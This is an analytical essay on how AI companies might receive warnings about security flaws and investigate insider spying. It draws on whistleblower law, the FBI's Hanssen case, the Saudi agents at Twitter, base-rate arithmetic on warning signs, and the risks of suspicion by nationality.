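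OpenAI replied that it takes all security reports seriously and had acted at once on the flaws that outside researchers reported, but acknowledged that it needs to move faster. A spokesperson also told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". This has some support. In September OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, so staff there can stop a release, at least when the company is under heavy public pressure.

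If the employees' accounts are accurate, enough people at OpenAI were willing to report weaknesses, but the executives who received their warnings had reasons not to act. A better reporting channel would therefore have achieved little unless the person receiving the reports could order a repair or take the matter to the board. A company could give each warning a named owner and a deadline, and send any still open after, say, 60 days to the board's security committee, which would then at least know what the executives had chosen not to fix.

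### When the same office hunts leakers

A security department that receives warnings about weaknesses usually also investigates leaks, and these jobs conflict. For example, an engineer might warn the department that the backup server has no alarm. If nothing happened for a month and a newspaper then described the unguarded server, the leak investigators would start with the people who knew about it, and the warning would put the engineer at the top of the list. Next time, a sensible engineer might say nothing, or go to the newspaper first and leave no record inside the company.

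The department also has a stake in the warning itself, since an unguarded server reflects badly on the people meant to guard it. Most security officers would presumably never start a leak inquiry to punish a critic, but employees can't see their motives, and Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it is to tell a leak inquiry from retaliation afterwards. At OpenAI, the same person can be responsible for both investigating insiders and receiving warnings, since Stuckey's team handles insider risk and he has also dealt with outsiders' reports about flaws.

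Ignoring employees' warnings can add to the insider threat. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. They argue that disgruntled employees are also less likely to point out vulnerabilities, and that complaint procedures help when staff can see that complaints lead to action. After reporting the same flaw three times without an answer, even an engineer with no wish to spy might listen more sympathetically to a stranger who claims to campaign for openness.

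A company can reduce the conflict by having employees report weaknesses to an office other than security, such as internal audit or an outside ombudsman. That office would pass the technical details to security but withhold the employee's name. If a leak followed, investigators would need the board committee's permission to learn who had made the report, and would have to show evidence beyond that person's knowledge of the weakness.

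Having the ombudsman withhold the names of employees who report flaws has two drawbacks. A real insider could report a minor flaw to look loyal, and the investigators would learn of it late. The engineers fixing the flaw may also need to ask the reporter questions, which the ombudsman would have to relay. Reports about colleagues should instead go to the insider-threat hub with the reporter's name attached, because investigators usually need to talk to the person who saw something. The hub should keep that name from the suspect and the suspect's team.

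### What the law and company policies protect

The Information, a technology news site, notes that federal rules already forbid companies from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. But a security weakness often breaks no law. If a company leaves a server without an alarm for three weeks, an engineer who complains about it has reported a bad decision but not necessarily wrongdoing.

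California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, adds protection for developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it, which is close to the feedback that the PERSEREC focus groups wanted.

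The engineer with the unguarded server could easily fall outside this protection. The law may not cover a product engineer's job, and the theft of a training method could cost the company a lot of money without endangering the public. The engineer would have a stronger case if the server held the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, addressed this gap by proposing to protect employees who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, including by theft. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the ground that these could expose trade secrets. They have a point, since a public description of a weakness is also useful to a spy. Employees should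 still be protected, but their reports should go to a regulator or a director who will keep them confidential.

Company policies have improved from a low starting point. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned. It has since dropped that requirement and updated its whistleblowing policy, after similar steps by Anthropic. When the Berlin-based AI Whistleblower Initiative asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A policy will reassure few employees if they can't easily find it or compare it with others.

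### What each arrangement encourages

In the table, "evidence" marks points based on the federal studies or a documented case, "reported" marks what employees told journalists, and "inference" marks reasoning from incentives.

| Arrangement | More likely to come out | Less likely to come out |
|---|---|---|
| Line management | Early talk about drinking, debts and other personal trouble (inference from the focus groups) | Personal trouble, once a manager has decided to handle it alone (evidence); weaknesses whose repair would delay a release (reported) |
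| Separate security function | Plain violations, from people who know the security staff (evidence); suspicions about a manager (inference) | Ambiguous behaviour, because people fear a harsh response (evidence); flaws in the department's own work (inference) |
| Divided arrangement | Worries from people who trust either their manager or security, but not both (inference) | Worries from people who don't know which of the two to tell (inference from the focus groups) |

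The evidence comes mostly from American government employees with clearances, and the focus groups had only 39 participants. None of it compares similar AI companies that organise security differently. It helps explain why people stay silent more than it helps predict how many more would speak up if a company moved its security department.

With those limits, two open routes for reports about colleagues seem best, because employees don't all have to trust the same person. One office needs to take responsibility for the case as soon as a report arrives by either route. Before the Fort Hood attack, the San Diego and Washington offices of the task force each believed that the other was watching Hasan's emails, and neither was. If an engineer tells a team lead about a colleague and another employee tells the hub, the hub should open one file, assign one person to handle it and tell both employees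 that it has received the report.

When employees report a security weakness, it matters less whether they go to a manager or the security department, since either may have caused the problem or may have to pay to fix it. Employees need a third recipient who has no release date to meet and doesn't investigate leaks.

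## Who will investigate, and whom

A report about a colleague has no effect unless somebody investigates it. Managers have reasons not to look for a spy in their own team, especially when the suspect is the company's best researcher, who could get an offer from a rival within a week.

An investigator in a separate department has nearly the opposite incentives. A case against a famous researcher brings attention and perhaps a bigger budget. Dropping it after a year means admitting that the year was wasted, and if the researcher later turns out to be a spy, people will remember who dropped the case. Managers are therefore likely to drop cases too early, while investigators are likely to pursue them for too long. The investigator's incentives change if the suspect is an executive who controls the department's budget.

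Dividing the work helps with both problems, because the research head can't close the case and the investigator doesn't choose the penalty. But it also lets everybody avoid an unpopular decision. The insider-threat hub can say it left the judgement to personnel, and personnel can say the hub never finished its inquiry.

### The FBI's search for Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. He spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001 and betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were later executed. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2003), a report on his case, concludes that he was often reckless and that weaknesses in the FBI kept him from being caught.

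In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviet authorities had arrested its two best sources in the KGB. A six-person task force tried to identify the FBI employees who had known about them, but the records were too poor, so it investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. A second team started with allegations from the 1950s and had reached only the 1960s when the FBI abandoned the project. A third examined more than 50 failed operations and thought a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation. In 1993 a joint FBI and CIA team listed 40 CIA employees who had known about the lost operations, but made no such list for the FBI.

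After Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI looked for another spy, reportedly even more damaging. It soon settled on a CIA officer, which the inspector general's team thought was a reasonable first choice given the evidence. A long investigation found no conclusive proof, but the squad in charge became convinced he was guilty. He had sometimes behaved suspiciously, and the squad believed that an objective, scientific process had identified him.

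Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts about the case, but they pressed the squad to finish and didn't question its assumptions. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated the officer's guilt as certain. Some of the managers expected prosecutors to reject the case for lack of evidence, though the FBI could have stopped it itself. But the FBI had left out important weaknesses and setbacks, so the Justice Department couldn't judge the case properly.

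In late 2000, while prosecutors were still reading the report, the FBI obtained information that identified Hanssen. The FBI later exonerated the CIA officer. Throughout the search, it had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

The FBI could investigate its own people, and in the 1990s it caught one of its agents, Earl Pitts, but it was reluctant to look inside the bureau unless a lead pointed to a particular employee. It received such a lead about Hanssen in 1990, when his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the inspector general's team believed that Wauck said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and no rule required him to pass it on.

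Hanssen also had ready explanations. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computer files, became nervous and reported the break-in as the discovery of a security flaw, and nobody questioned him. A few years later, technicians found that he had tried to install a password-cracking program, and he said he needed it to connect a colour printer. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file. Meanwhile, he was searching the FBI's case system for his own name and address. The system could record these searches, but the FBI checked such records only after an allegation. In 1999 he came across the spy investigation in that system, and within a day he had the CIA suspect's name.

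### What the two reviews recommended

William Webster, who had created the CIA's Counterintelligence Center while director of the agency, led the first review. He had also led the FBI from 1978 to 1987, so he was partly reviewing his own tenure. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002) describes an organisation in which agents saw security duties as bad for their careers, and responsibility for security was spread across eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices. After the attacks of September 2001, senior managers barely consulted security staff before removing access restrictions from the computer system Hanssen had exploited, because the restrictions were slowing the investigation.

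Webster's group wanted an independent Office of Security whose head would report to the FBI director and could raise serious problems directly. This would make security an almost entirely separate function. The group also wanted a proper career path for security officers, to give able people a reason to stay.

The inspector general's team paid more attention to the search for spies. It recommended a permanent unit solely to investigate whether somebody had penetrated the FBI. The unit would be part of the existing counterespionage section, where a spy might also be working, so the team proposed several outside checks. Senior officials from the CIA and other agencies would take turns in an operational post in the section. Justice Department prosecutors would participate fully in an investigation once it focused on one suspect. Written rules would require supervisors who might be suspects to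 step aside.

The two proposals are compatible but address different failures. An independent security office might have noticed the password program and read the search logs. It might not have stopped the pursuit of the CIA officer, because the squad already had specialists, money and plenty of freedom. The squad lacked someone with access to the file and a duty to argue for another suspect. An AI company could assign that job to an investigator from outside the case and require the hub to state the weaknesses of its evidence in every report to the board.

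The inspector general found in 2007 that the FBI had improved its system security but had not finished all the changes, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007). The FBI said it still agreed with every recommendation.

### The Saudi agents at Twitter

Twitter, a private company, had a similar problem. Its employee Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, persuaded prominent people in the Middle East to use the site. BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter* uses the FBI's complaint and interviews with former staff to describe how Saudi officials recruited him. In 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked him to verify a television personality's account. A tour of Twitter's headquarters followed. He later met a Saudi official in London, who gave him a luxury watch. He then looked up private details of two critics of the Saudi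 government. The Supreme Court put the official's payments to him at $300,000 in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026).

Abouammo could look up accounts only a few at a time. In February 2015 he introduced his contacts to Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running and had much wider access. The FBI alleges that Alzabarah took data on more than 6,000 users within six months. He apparently took most of it on one day in June, when he allegedly opened the data of about 5,502 users, according to Claims Journal's *Spies in Silicon Valley* (2020). An alarm for bulk access should have caught that day's activity.

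Twitter seems to have acted only after an outside warning. Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018) relays a New York Times report that Western officials told the company in late 2015 that Alzabarah had agreed to spy. Twitter investigated and found no evidence that he had handed over data. On 2 December managers accused him of accessing users' accounts without permission, took his laptop and escorted him out. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, and no court has tried him.

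A former executive told BuzzFeed News that Twitter's general counsel had described the departure as "this crazy thing" and told him never to talk about it. Secrecy is useful while an inquiry is under way, but by then the suspect had left the country. Keeping quiet mainly protected the company's reputation and prevented other employees from learning how foreign governments recruit people. One of Abouammo's former colleagues said nobody had warned the team to expect such approaches. Twitter later said it had changed its training and internal systems because of the case.

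Twitter's users had more to lose than the company did. Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) reports on Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker whom a Saudi court sentenced to 20 years in prison. How the government linked him to his anonymous account is still unknown, so his case can't be firmly attributed to either employee. But it shows why a company should consider harm to outsiders when it decides how thoroughly to investigate.

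A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeal court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed one part of the verdict, which concerned a fake invoice rather than his work for Saudi Arabia. He had made the invoice in Seattle while FBI agents waited downstairs, so prosecutors should not have tried him for it in San Francisco.

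### What Twitter's head of security said

Peiter Zatko ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That September he told senators that Twitter lacked the resources and motivation to look for foreign agents. Duffy and Fung, in *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks*, report his claim that he had warned another executive about a suspected agent in a foreign office. He said the executive replied, "since we already have one, what is the problem if we have more?", and wanted to keep expanding the office. Zatko also said that Twitter usually learned of foreign agents only from outside bodies such as the FBI, partly because it did not log who had opened what.

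Twitter called his allegations "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". It said that foreign governments did not influence its hiring and that it used background checks and monitoring to protect data. The Washington Times (2022) adds that the company said it fired him for poor performance. Zatko may therefore have had a grudge, and the remark about the office depends on his word. But Twitter declined to respond to a detailed list of his claims, and an executive who wanted to expand abroad would have an obvious reason not to look for a spy there. If his account is true, Zatko had a senior title and his own department but lacked the power to open an important case.

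### How many flags are wrong

After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried that innocent people would fail. The worry was reasonable, because even a good warning system mostly flags innocent people. Another example, with invented numbers, shows how much a second warning sign can help.

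If a company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are spies, a test that flags 90% of spies and 1% of innocent people will flag, on average, 1.8 spies and about 50 innocent people. Only about 3.5% of the people flagged will be spies.

Suppose the company has a second sign that is equally accurate and independent of the first, so that an innocent person who shows the first sign is no more likely than any other innocent person to show the second, and the same holds among spies. The chance that an innocent person shows both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which gives an average of about 0.5 innocent people. The chance that a spy shows both is 90% of 90%, or 81%, which gives an average of about 1.6 spies. If the company flags only people who show both signs, it gets about two flags, and roughly three-quarters of them are right. But each spy's chance of escaping detection rises from 10% to 19%.

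| Who the company flags | Average number of flags | Share that are right | Chance of missing each spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the first sign | 52 | 3.5% | 10% |
| Anyone with either sign | 101 | 2% | 1% |
| Only people with both signs, if independent | 2 | 76% | 19% |
| Only people with both signs, if related | 17 | 10% | 19% |

This is a good argument for pooling records. The IT department may hold one sign, such as unusual downloads, and personnel another, such as undeclared outside work. Each department has a list of about 52 names and can't tell which ones matter. A hub that compares the lists and investigates only those on both can leave nearly all the innocent people alone. If it investigates everyone on either list, 101 people come under suspicion, and pooling does innocent staff more harm than good.

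In the last row, the signs are related. Suppose the first sign is a login from abroad and the second is frequent contact with foreigners. An engineer who visits their parents overseas may show both for the same innocent reason. If 30% of the innocent people with the first sign also have the second, the company flags about 17 people, and only one in ten is a spy. An analyst who assumed the signs were independent would think each of the 17 was probably guilty.

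Investigators can also make signs related by interpreting one in light of another. Once the FBI squad suspected the CIA officer, it read his ambiguous behaviour as further evidence, although the same behaviour might have meant nothing in somebody else. A company can reduce this problem by having one analyst assess the downloads and another assess the outside work, without telling either what the other has found.

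The hub should keep records of single warning signs for a fixed period, because a second sign may arrive much later. Wauck's report about the cash and Hanssen's password program came years apart. Neither proved that Hanssen was a spy, but together they would have justified checking his computer searches, which he could hardly have explained.

### Suspicion by nationality

Nationality is a poor sign of spying, though a tempting one because every company already has it on file. According to Mint, several Trump administration officials regard AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 staff are foreign nationals and, as the most favourable case, that both spies are among them. If the company flagged all 2,000, only one in every 1,000 people flagged would be a spy. Nationality also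 adds little to signs such as foreign travel, foreign contacts and money sent to relatives, because it is correlated with them.

It would have missed Hanssen too, an American who went to mass every day and was strongly anti-communist. If Twitter had watched only Saudi citizens, it would have overlooked Abouammo, who led the Saudis to Alzabarah.

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the best-known recent example of a campaign organised around one country. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to stop economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors also charged a number of academics with hiding Chinese posts or funding. When MIT Technology Review counted the cases in late 2021, nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants. Many cases were unfinished and some defendants were out of reach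 in China, so the low figure doesn't show that the rest were innocent.

FBI agents suspected Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of spying and watched him for nearly two years. They found no spying, but prosecutors charged him with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA. A judge acquitted him in September 2021. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after Energy Department officials said he had not needed to declare the Chinese ties he was accused of hiding. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, it said it had found no bias in prosecutors' decisions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

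Hu's case suggests that if an inquiry into spying finds only an undeclared side job, the company should punish the employee as it would anyone else who had one. Otherwise investigators can justify a failed inquiry by finding some smaller offence. Chen's case suggests that before accusing anyone of breaking the disclosure rules, a company should ask the person who runs them what the rules require.

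An employee should also hear the evidence and be able to answer it before losing their job, unless this would endanger a police investigation. If the company suspends someone during an inquiry, it should keep paying them and avoid telling their team why. Once a year, an outside reviewer could compare how often inquiries into staff of different nationalities end without a finding. If 95% of inquiries into Chinese employees ended that way, compared with 60% of the others, the hub would probably be opening inquiries into Chinese employees on weaker evidence.

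### Closing a case, investigating an executive and calling the FBI

The three arrangements differ most when somebody has to make an awkward decision.

| Decision | Line management | Separate security function | Divided arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a case | Research head, who may want the researcher back at work | Head of security, who may not want to admit a mistake | Head of the hub, with a second signature from outside the hub |
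| Investigating an executive | Chief executive, who may be a friend or a suspect | Head of security, whose budget the executive may control | Board committee, using outside investigators |
| Calling the FBI | Research head or chief executive, who may fear publicity | Head of security, who may call too early | Head of the hub, after consulting the general counsel |

One investigator closed Google's first inquiry into Linwei Ding after Ding signed a statement, and one supervisor dismissed Wauck's concern about Hanssen. Requiring a second signature would make it less likely that a concern is dropped too early, provided the second person has to read the file and say what would justify reopening it. The research head should not be the one who signs, but should be able to offer innocent explanations for the evidence.

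Executives need a different procedure because they have broader access than most employees and can more easily stop an inquiry. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General suggested more frequent checks for FBI employees with unusually broad access, and a company could do the same for its executives and security staff. The head of the hub should be able to take evidence about an executive to the board committee without asking the chief executive. The committee should choose an outside law firm and set aside money for it before any case arises, since directors may find it hard to hire someone to investigate a chief executive they work with every month.

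The hub's own staff can also be suspects. Hanssen ran a counterintelligence database early in his career and later used another system to check whether anyone was investigating him. A company's case system should therefore alert an outside auditor whenever an employee searches for their own name. Very few employees have an honest reason to run such a search, so the alerts would inconvenience almost nobody.

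Calling the FBI early gives the company access to investigative powers the company lacks. Twitter could see which accounts Alzabarah had opened but found no proof that he had passed anything on. The FBI later searched his Apple account and found a note about the job he wanted from a Saudi official. Timing also matters. Twitter confronted Alzabarah before anybody could stop him from leaving. In contrast, OpenAI and the FBI had evidence against Abdulrahman Alfozan before he knew they suspected him.

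Calling the FBI too early also causes problems. If the company in the example gave the FBI all 52 names, it would draw federal agents' attention to about 50 innocent people, and the agents would have little reason to take its next list seriously. The company may also lose control over how long the suspect stays at work. A sensible rule would be to call once two independent signs point to the same person and at least one suggests that a foreign government is involved. The rule would also require a call before confronting anyone who could leave the country. In less certain cases, the general counsel can describe the problem to an agent without naming the employee.

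The FBI also offers help before a company has a suspect. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, says in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that regional FBI offices will brief AI developers on the threats specific to their company. He also says he has met people at smaller companies who hadn't thought about such threats at all, especially where investors were pressing them to launch products.

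Companies also need a clear rule for who is told about FBI warnings. Zatko testified that the bureau had told Twitter's corporate and physical security team about a Chinese agent on the payroll, according to Engadget's *Twitter whistleblower says company had Chinese agent on payroll*. He learned of the warning about a week before he was dismissed, and it is unclear whether anyone at Twitter acted on it. A company could require whoever receives such a warning to tell both the head of the hub and the board committee within a day, so that it isn't lost if one person leaves.

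The FBI is also an imperfect safeguard. From 1992 to 1994 Hanssen ran the headquarters unit that dealt with economic espionage and stolen trade secrets, and field offices complained that he rejected too many of their proposed investigations. A company should keep its own copy of the evidence and, if the bureau declines a case, ask it to put the decision in writing.

### A flotation and the duty to disclose

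Going public makes an inquiry much more expensive for a company. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion. At a valuation of $1 trillion, news of a theft that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $10 billion. The executives who could open a case usually own shares, as do the employees who might report a theft.

Securities law, by contrast, pushes companies to disclose. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose facts that would matter to buyers, who can sue if it leaves one out. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gave publicly traded companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is important, a decision they must make without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure to protect national security, which gives a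 company with a secret inquiry another reason to contact the FBI early.

These duties have gaps. A stolen weights file would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, but a researcher memorising a training method and explaining it to a rival might not. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

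Disclosure rules can even discourage an inquiry, because a company can't disclose a theft it hasn't discovered. An executive who wants a smooth flotation may prefer not to investigate an odd download until the shares are on sale. The board committee should see every open case before the company publishes its prospectus. Outside lawyers should also review the cases the hub closed in the previous year, when people at the company had the most to gain from closing them.
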